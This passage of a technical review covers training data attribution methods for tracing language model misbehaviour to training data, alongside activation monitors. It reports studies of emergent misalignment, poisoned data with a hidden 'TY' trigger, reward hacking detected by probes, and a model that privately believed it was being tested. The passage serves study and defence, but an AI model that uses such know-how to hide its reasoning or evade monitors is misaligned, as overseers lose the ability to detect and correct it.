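Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with low-rank adapters on four datasets, which contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model from 0 to 100 for how evil or sycophantic its answers were.

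Each method ranked the training examples by their contribution to the trait. The researchers removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again and compared the new scores. For the gradient methods, they used the fine-tuned model's own answers as queries and averaged the gradients of the five answers that showed the trait most strongly.

For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two faster methods matched or beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice. The ranking also identified small groups of examples with a large effect. Training on the full mixture of secure and insecure code gave the model an evil score of about 1, while training on just the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

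The vector filter did worst on the maths data, where it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 instead of 72. This mistake doesn't sound evil, so its projection onto the evil direction is probably uninformative, even though training on many such mistakes can make a model malicious. On the maths data, the projection difference worked better than the vector filter but was less reliable than the gradient methods.

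This is a serious weakness for an evaluator, because reading the examples would not help with the maths data either. When harmful training data looks harmful, a person or a judge model can find it without any attribution method.

Other results favoured the faster methods. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference performed best of the four methods on opinions and medical advice. The model already gave some sycophantic answers before fine-tuning, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting its own answer helped identify examples that would make it more sycophantic. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a concept direction, including the vector filter.

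The methods often disagreed about individual examples. On three datasets, scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although the two methods differ only in the query gradient. The vector filter and the projection difference nearly always agreed more closely with Concept Influence than with influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure different kinds of influence.

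Two rankings can agree only weakly and still both do well in the removal test, because when half the dataset is harmful, there are many ways to choose a large group of harmful examples. The test is therefore better evidence that these scores can help clean a dataset than that they can identify a single example as the cause.

### Tests on ordinary training data

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its score from 38 to 67 on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions over several turns, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

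Training on the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same MT-Bench score of 67. No other combination of method and data size did better. But the improvement is 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and some of it may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data used.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides stronger evidence about a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The behaviour arose in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. Afterwards, the model complied with some harmful requests if they ended with a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request also set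 a limit of 50 words.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation of the refusal from that of the harmful answer, and averaged the differences to get a direction. For each training pair, they took the difference between the accepted and rejected answers and measured its cosine similarity with that direction. This resembles the projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own, so the model doesn't have to generate anything for the training data.

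Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a gradient method or a judge model did by removing the same number. The judge and the gradient method did better at the smallest number of pairs tested. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 pairs instead cut the behaviour by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at maths.

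Scoring the full dataset took about 12 H100-hours, or $30. The gradient method took 128 H100-hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500. The $30 does not include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 harmful requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from the model before and after DPO. A judge model then scored all 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so the comparison between those two methods is fair, but a judge doesn't need the prompts, only a description of the behaviour.

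### Finding traits nobody has named

A concept score ranks the data for one trait, and the evaluator has to know which trait to look for. SAE features can reduce the need to know this in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used them to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, an open preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. For each pair, they recorded which features were more active in the accepted answer than in the rejected one. They grouped related features and looked for kinds of data in which one group was consistently more active in the accepted answers.

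They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its features changed. The predictions for groups of features across the dataset matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, perhaps because many such groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method showed that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. It also showed that the model would learn to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and these links were almost always invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work, reports that even knowing the source, the researchers could only partly remove the invented links and a tendency to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

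Kowal and colleagues tried a related approach on a tiny language model with a hidden trigger. They used a variant of SAEs to compare the model's features before and after it learned the trigger, and selected those that appeared only afterwards. Ranking the training data by Concept Influence on these features separated triggered from ordinary examples with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. They did not need to know the trigger, but half the training examples contained it, which would be unusual in practice.

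### When removing the data changes nothing

The vector filter measures whether a text expresses a trait, and the projection difference measures whether it expresses the trait more than the model's own answer does. Neither calculates what would happen if the text were left out of training. Rosser and Lee found that accounting for this can make a large difference.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a linear probe, a judge model and a score based on activation changes. Removing the top 10% or 25% generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing the same number at random, with one clear exception, the refusal of harmful requests.

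Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest for this behaviour did not make it less common. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on programming problems, every behaviour except refusal still became more common.

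Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers brings out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples causes the behaviours, and ranking the examples will be misleading however well it identifies relevant text. They used a small adapter and 1% of the original data, so full-scale fine-tuning might give different results.

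The same scores worked when the source of the behaviour was concentrated in one part of the training data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained on the rest.

| Method used to choose removals | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
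| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

The judge did best because the risky advice was easy to recognise. EK-FAC did little better than random removal, although Kowal and colleagues had found gradient methods more reliable on average. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation score did but left twice as many misaligned answers, so some risky examples must have caused more harm than others.

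The activation score compares how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a training example with how it shifts them on queries that show the behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that, across 24 models each fine-tuned for a different trait, about half the length of the average shift lay along a direction common to all of them. A score that does not remove this shared part will partly measure the effect of fine-tuning in general. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not have opposite directions, so a low score for one trait is weak evidence that a text teaches its opposite.

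Estimating how a model would behave without certain examples does not guarantee that removing them will work either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four language models, to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour reliably, and by more than rewriting random examples did. Goodfire's result with swapped preference labels also suggests that a ranking can be more useful for deciding which data to correct than which to delete.

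### Concepts in image models

The same idea applies to image generators. Suppose a model draws the cartoon character Pikachu in pencil. An attribution method that traces the whole image may return other pencil drawings, but the character's owner wants to know which training images the model learned Pikachu from.

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loss for the whole image with one for the concept. Diffusion models create an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. Concept-TRAK compares the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", and uses the difference as the direction that represents Pikachu. It then compares compressed gradients as TRAK does, so it takes about as much computation as TRAK and more than a vector filter.

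Concept-TRAK's advantage is greatest for combinations missing from the training data. In one test, the training images contained red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. When the model generated a red triangle, 85% of Concept-TRAK's ten highest-ranked training images had the colour or shape being traced. Methods that traced the whole image reached 50% at most, because they usually found the triangles but not the red images. On photographs of faces with an unseen combination of features, Concept-TRAK reached 97%, compared with 67% for the best alternative.

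In another test, a text-to-image model learned a new word from a few example images, and the method had to find those images among 100,000 others. On a sample of 48 cases, the share it found in the top ten rose from 4% with TRAK to 26% with the concept loss, and to 96% after further changes that made the gradients more stable. But the model's parameters stayed fixed while it learned the word, so the example images had affected only the word's representation. The result shows that the method can match a concept to the images that define it, which is weaker evidence than retraining with images removed would provide.

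## Searching by representation or by text at query time

Ranking training data by a concept gives the same list of examples for every malicious answer. To get a list for one particular answer while someone is waiting, an operator can instead search for training data that resemble that answer. The search can compare the model's activations, vectors from a separately trained encoder, or the words in the text.

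### Nearest neighbours among activations

*Representation similarity* runs every training example through the model once and stores one activation vector for each. The score of example zᵢ for a query q is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

s(q, zᵢ) = a(q) · a(zᵢ) / ( ‖a(q)‖ ‖a(zᵢ)‖ ).

Li and colleagues tested a version that uses the last layer's activation at the last token. For GPT-2 small, this activation has 768 numbers, so the vectors for all 232,585 training sequences fit in 341 MiB. Scoring them against 487 queries took 0.15 seconds, but the LDS was only 0.010, with a margin of error of 0.009, which is barely better than a random ranking.

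On OLMo-3-7B, the vectors took up 17 GiB and 1,000 queries took 7.3 seconds. The tail-patch score was 0.144%, compared with 0.495% for a LoRIF index, which took 35.6 seconds. Tail-patch scores favour gradient methods, so they may exaggerate this gap. LDS does not have this bias.

Two texts with similar activations put the model in a similar state, but training on one may not change the model's prediction of the other. If the model already predicts a training text almost perfectly, the text's gradient is close to zero and training on it barely changes the model, yet it can still be the query's nearest neighbour. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request may also have similar activations, although training on one makes the other less likely.

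Using the last token's activation may also have lowered the score on GPT-2 small. The training text is cut into 512-token blocks, so the last token can fall in the middle of a sentence, and its activation mostly reflects the model's prediction of the next word.

The method is still attractive for very large datasets because it needs little storage. It would need about 120 terabytes for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, divided into texts of 1,024 tokens, and a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The smallest LoRIF index would need about 600 terabytes. Nearest-neighbour software can search the stored vectors without reading every one.

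### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, add a small gradient to the comparison. Their method, *RepT*, stores two vectors for each example, joined end to end:

h(z) = [ a_last , ∂L/∂a_first ].

The first vector is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. Moving that activation a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, which makes the training answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the query's h and the training example's h.

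For Llama-2-7B, a parameter gradient has about seven billion numbers. The model's activation at one token has only 4,096, so the gradient with respect to that activation does too. RepT also doesn't need to compute weight gradients, and its backward pass can stop at the layer where it takes the activation. To choose that layer, RepT compares neighbouring layers on a small set of examples and picks the point where the activations change most. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one.

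RepT adds the similarities of its two parts, so a training example can rank highly just because its prompt resembles the query's. Comparing parameter gradients for a single token multiplies the two similarities instead, so both parts have to match.

Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small amount of planted bad data. The harmful data paired dangerous requests with compliant answers. The poisoned data had the trigger "TY" before the prompt and an insult in the answer. The factual errors replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with Na, or Canada with Korea. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, as a range across the three models.

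| Planted data | Share of training set | RepT | Best of six gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Poisoned data | 5% | 99.9–100% | 5–10% |
| Ag replaced by Na | 10% | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 10% | 88–92% | 34–45% |

The gradient methods did little better than chance on the poisoned data. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the methods' poor performance to gradient length, which tends to be greater for short answers and can distort the ranking.

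These tests suit RepT because the planted examples resemble both one another and the queries. Every poisoned prompt starts with the same trigger, which also appears in the test prompts, so comparing prompts alone could find many of the poisoned examples. The researchers did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, so the results show that RepT can find a known group of bad examples but not that it can predict the effect of deleting them. The researchers also say that behaviours arising from many texts, such as subtle biases, need further study.

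How much time RepT saves depends on how the developer trained the model. For Llama-2-7B with a low-rank adapter, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for *LESS*, a method that compares compressed gradients. With an adapter on the 70-billion-parameter version, RepT was slightly slower than LESS, at 4.97 hours against 4.76. But after full fine-tuning of the smaller model, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140, because LESS then had to compute and compress gradients for every weight.

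RepT stores about 14 kilobytes per example for the smaller model, so a search is fast once the vectors have been computed, though each query still needs a short backward pass.

RepT can also point to individual words in the training data. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every token of a training answer, and RepT compares each of these gradients with the combined gradient of the query's answer. When a model gave Na as the element with atomic number 47, this comparison highlighted "Na" in the training examples.

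### Training an encoder to predict influence

Representation similarity uses vectors that were not designed for attribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces *AirRep*, a method that instead trains a small text encoder so that similarity between its vectors predicts influence.

AirRep's encoder learns from real training runs. Sun and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset, and measured each model's loss on 10,000 other texts. They repeated this 100 times with new data, producing 10,000 fine-tuned models. The encoder learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a text. Unlike a datamodel, AirRep fits a function of the text, so it can also score examples that were in none of the runs.

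AirRep scores a subset S for a query q by

f(q, S) = e(q) · Σᵢ αᵢ e(zᵢ), where αᵢ = exp |e(q) · e(zᵢ)| / Σⱼ exp |e(q) · e(zⱼ)|.

Here e is the encoder's output, a list of 384 numbers. The weights αᵢ emphasise the examples with the strongest predicted effect, positive or negative, so that hundreds of irrelevant examples do not outweigh a few relevant ones.

Sun and colleagues measured LDS on four instruction datasets that they had kept out of the encoder's training:

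| Method | Numbers stored per example | Average LDS |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 384 | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.185 |
| LoGra | 1,152 | 0.138 |
| The same encoder before training | 384 | 0.077 |
| Last-layer activations | 896 | 0.039 |

AirRep also processed examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Most of its lead in accuracy came from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, FLAN and Tulu, it led by only 0.003 to 0.014. Without the weights αᵢ, its average LDS fell to 0.198. An evaluator who ranks single examples does not use those weights, so AirRep's advantage may be smaller in that case.

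Preparing AirRep takes more computation than preparing LoGra, but processing each additional example takes much less. Sun and colleagues calculated that, with an encoder trained from scratch for a new task, the two methods break even at 475,000 examples, after 5.6 hours on an A100 GPU. In 24 hours, AirRep could process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. This calculation uses an encoder trained on about 100,000 examples, which was enough to match the smaller version of LoGra. The encoder in the table was trained on ten million.

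A trained encoder can be reused on other models. The one trained on runs of the half-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the best gradient methods on models with up to seven billion parameters. But the encoder's only input is text, so it gives the same scores for any model trained on the same data and can't be used to explain why one checkpoint gives harmful answers and another does not.

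*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small encoder for a particular model. It computes the model's gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, and trains the encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings. This avoids fine-tuning thousands of models, but the gradient scores leave out curvature, and the encoder learns any errors in them.

In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, Influcoder had an average precision of 0.646 and took about six minutes, including four minutes of preparation, while LESS scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes. Kachler and colleagues warn that the encoder's accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data missing from its training. This is a problem for an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour, because they may not know which data to include.

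### Ranking texts by their words

Text search needs no model at all. The standard method, *BM25*, gives a document a high score if it contains many of the query's words, especially rare ones:

BM25(q, d) = Σ_{t ∈ q} IDF(t) × f(t, d) (k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k (1 − b + b |d| / m) ].

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t appears in document d, |d| is the document's length, and m is the average length. Typical settings are k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. The first factor measures how rare the word is. If n of the N documents contain it,

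IDF(t) = ln [ (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ].

In a collection of a million documents, a word that appears in 1,000 of them has an IDF of 6.9, while a word that appears in half of them has an IDF of 0.

The second factor limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1, two as 1.43 and ten as 2.17, and the total never exceeds 2.5. In a document twice as long as average, one occurrence counts as 0.69, because a longer document is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

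BM25 is fast because the software keeps a list of the documents that contain each word and reads only the lists for words in the query. But the word "physician" in a training text adds nothing to that text's score for a query about a "doctor". BM25 would therefore tend to miss texts related to the query only in meaning, which were often the most influential for Grosse and colleagues' largest model.

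### Finding exact matches with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that searches a model's entire training corpus for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. The corpus of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the models it covers, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. For answers averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents. It runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and keeps its index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

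The index is a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a search that halves the list at each step can find them in about 40 steps.

For each token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds where the text from that token onward would go in the sorted list. The entry just before or just after that place contains the longest match in the corpus, so one lookup per token is enough. The tool then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

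Most of the remaining matches are common phrases. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, which is 23 matches for an answer of average length. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and uses BM25 to rank them by their similarity to the whole conversation. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

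An exact match proves that a passage was in the training data, which is useful for checking facts or detecting copied text, but it does not show that the document caused the answer. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes out the calculation 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210. The same calculation appears in its post-training data, but the model could have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples, so deleting the matching document might not change the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

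Matches may also fall outside the part of the answer that an evaluator wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. A small share is expected because decisions are short, but an evaluator trying to explain a harmful decision would have little matching text to examine.

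Text search can miss the real source when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many programs. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares sets of code fingerprints.

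The highlighted text can also be misleading. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches for display, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus.

### Monitors that read activations

A run-time monitor can check an answer much faster than any of these searches because it doesn't look at the training data. The simplest kind multiplies the model's activations by a concept direction and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes use a signal in the activations that accompanies the cheating, and they can run in real time.

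Other monitors translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. The operator does not have to choose a concept to look for beforehand, but writing a description takes far more computation than a dot product.

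During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They can also help auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The interpretability team at Anthropic, Claude's developer, now works partly on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words.

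Even a perfectly reliable monitor would detect only that a concept such as deception was active, not which training examples taught the model to deceive.

### Linking a monitor to the training data

An operator could rank the training data in advance for each direction that the monitor uses, then look up the matching list when the monitor raises an alarm. Lists of 10,000 examples for each of 1,000 concepts would take about 80 megabytes at eight bytes per entry, so the lookup would be almost instant.

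The software could make the list specific to one answer by re-ranking the 10,000 examples by their similarity to that answer, which would take milliseconds with stored vectors. AirRep's vectors would probably be a better choice than raw activations, because representation similarity has a low LDS. For a serious incident, an evaluator could compute gradients for just these examples, which would take a little over three hours at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured.

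The second ranking cannot recover an example that the first one missed. The vector filter sometimes failed to find the wrong maths solutions that made a model malicious, so a list based on it could leave out the cause. A false alarm would also produce a list of plausible but irrelevant examples, and nothing in the list would reveal the mistake.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a live monitor together with such a ranking. The closest evidence is Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2 7B, which used an activation direction to rank preference pairs. Removing the highest-ranked pairs made a harmful behaviour rarer. The same direction could score live answers, but the experiment tested only the ranking. A full test would remove the examples that the ranking lists after an alarm, retrain the model, and check whether the same prompts set off the alarm less often than they do after removing random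 examples.

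## How accurate the affordable methods are

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from researchers who introduced a method and chose how to test it. LoRIF's LDS and the single removals in the trajectory experiments measure how well scores predict the results of retraining, but they give little idea of why a ranking goes wrong. The cause is easier to find when researchers already know which examples taught the model something.

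### Invented facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues published their recall test on invented facts, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in October 2026. In the main experiments, they taught Qwen3.5-4B 50 functions that each return a fixed value. Between 1 and 50 documents describe each function, in styles such as a tutorial, a test file or a cheat sheet. The queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is", a wording that never appears in these documents. In a second task, the model learns rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to a queue called Birch, and is then asked about a "valise".

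The table gives recall of the source documents, averaged over three training runs for most methods. A random ranking would score 0.01 to 0.02. For the "distractors" column, Yu and colleagues added one-line texts that copy the query's wording and give the same answer but are about other functions. The last two columns are averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | 1 document per function | 50 documents per function | With distractors | Sorting rules |
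|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| LoGra | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Last-token activations | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

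TRAK and EK-FAC got worse as more documents described the same function. Some of TRAK's decline comes from compression, since the version with longer vectors kept a recall of 0.51. TrackStar ran without its query matrix and its optimiser correction, so the full method might have done better.

The task was easy for BM25 because a function's name is a rare word that appears in the query and in every document about that function. The sorting rules also share distinctive words with their queries. An evaluator tracing a general tendency to give harmful advice has no such word to search for. Still, the gradient methods mostly missed evidence that was plainly in the text.

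### Evidence in a few tokens

A document in CATT has about 240 tokens, and only a few state the function's value. The usual influence score averages over all 240 tokens. If five tokens each score 1 and the rest average zero, the document scores about 0.02, and a little noise in the other 235 can push it far down the ranking.

The loss function makes this worse. The usual training loss for a token with probability p is the cross-entropy, −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

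∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the negative log-odds gradient at p = 0.5, and a hundredth as long at p = 0.99. After fine-tuning, the model assigns high probability to the tokens that state the invented fact, so cross-entropy gives almost no weight to the tokens that matter most. For one document about a sorting rule, switching from cross-entropy to negative log-odds changed the highest-scoring tokens from names of objects to words for the outcome, and raised the document's rank from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

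The same factor explains why TRAK failed completely with distractors. TRAK uses log-odds gradients but then multiplies each score by 1 minus the average probability of the document's tokens. This factor was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had nearly memorised, and almost 0.2 for the distractors, which it predicted less well. The distractors therefore got about 20 times the weight.

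Yu and colleagues computed the gradients from a new loss, negative log-odds, and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. For a plain gradient dot product on one model with distractors, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top-ten average, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 percentage points (the dot product).

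With both changes, the dot product did as well as EK-FAC on the invented functions, even though it ignores curvature. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC still did better, scoring 0.55 to the dot product's 0.31. TrackStar reached only 0.13 with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect that scaling every gradient to length 1 favours very short texts, but they did not test this.

Changing the loss adds almost no computation. Selecting tokens adds more because the software has to score every token separately, which increased the time for EK-FAC on 2,500 documents by about 45%. Methods that compress each layer, such as LoGra and TrackStar, took about 2.5 times as long because they needed a second pass over the data. A gradient index that stores one summed gradient per document can use the new loss but cannot select tokens, because the sum no longer separates them.

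Both changes may help less with pretraining data. The models in CATT were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, which is why p was so close to 1. A model trained on a text only once usually predicts it with less confidence, so cross-entropy suppresses less of the signal. CATT also uses single-token answers, whereas a harmful answer may be several paragraphs long.

### What happens after removal

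Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark that links facts to the training examples that state them. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. The benchmark labels 11,522 examples as stating one of these facts. For each method, they removed the examples it ranked highest for each fact, keeping the number removed the same across methods, and then retrained the model, using eight random seeds for the gradient methods.

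The table gives the fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, compared with retraining on all the data. A larger fall means the removed examples mattered more.

| Examples removed | Fall with the original score | Fall with negative log-odds | Marked examples among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC's top-ranked | 30 | 44 | 17%, then 27% |
| TRAK's top-ranked | 8 | 40 | 13%, then 24% |
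| Gradient dot product's top-ranked | 7 | 22 | 8%, then 17% |
| BM25's top-ranked | 15 | – | 76% |
| All marked examples | 9 | – | 100% |

Keeping only the top ten tokens raised EK-FAC's result slightly further, to 46 points, so here the loss made most of the difference.

EK-FAC beat the dot product by more than 20 points with either loss, so curvature is still valuable. But TRAK with the new loss beat EK-FAC with the old one, 40 points to 30, while using a much smaller curvature matrix. When both used the new loss, they differed by only four points, about the size of the error in TRAK's result. An evaluator should therefore change the loss before adopting a more accurate curvature approximation.

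The bottom two rows are more surprising. Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25 found most of those examples, yet removing its choices lowered accuracy less than removing EK-FAC's choices, fewer than a third of which were marked as stating a fact. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023 when they compared TRAK with BM25.

An example can affect an answer without stating the fact. To answer a question about someone's birthplace, a model has to learn that the answer should be a place, and it can learn this from sentences about other people. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds by about 15 points, while accuracy on unrelated kinds of facts hardly changed. The model had probably learned from the removed data how to answer a type of question, as well as the answers themselves.

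BM25's results differ between benchmarks partly because some test whether a method finds the examples that contain a fact, while others test whether it finds the examples that caused the model's answer. BM25 often does well at finding examples that contain the fact, which someone needs when checking a claim against its sources. Gradient methods tend to do better at finding the examples that caused the answer, which an evaluator needs to change the model's behaviour.

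### Corpora with a property removed

CATT's facts are artificial, and the model learned them in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues studied ordinary text and models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They took the test sentences that only the full-corpus model got right in the filtering experiments described earlier, and checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed data.

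Each test compares a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text and for one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The fourth column shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods.

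| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with the property | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% | Worse |
| "Not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 19% | 15% | 35% | Worse |
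| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was the best on facts. Comparing gradients without curvature was the weakest method throughout.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is unsurprising, since the two test sentences differ only in the word "himself". For facts, the same subtraction hurt BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ended up searching for "France" and gave sentences that never mention Paris about the same score as those that do. It did much better when ranking sentences by the correct statement alone.

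That simpler ranking is closer to an evaluator's situation, because an evaluator often has no incorrect version to subtract. For the influence methods, omitting the subtraction made little difference on facts, questions and "there are" sentences, but the subtraction was essential on reflexives and words like "anymore". An evaluator tracing harmful answers could use a refusal to the same request as the contrasting text, much as Goodfire constructed a direction from harmful answers and refusals.

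Many of the misses were related to the property. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC gave high ranks to sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". For the Wikipedia facts, only 19% of its top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling the gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Yu and colleagues suspect that the same scaling caused TrackStar's trouble with distractors.

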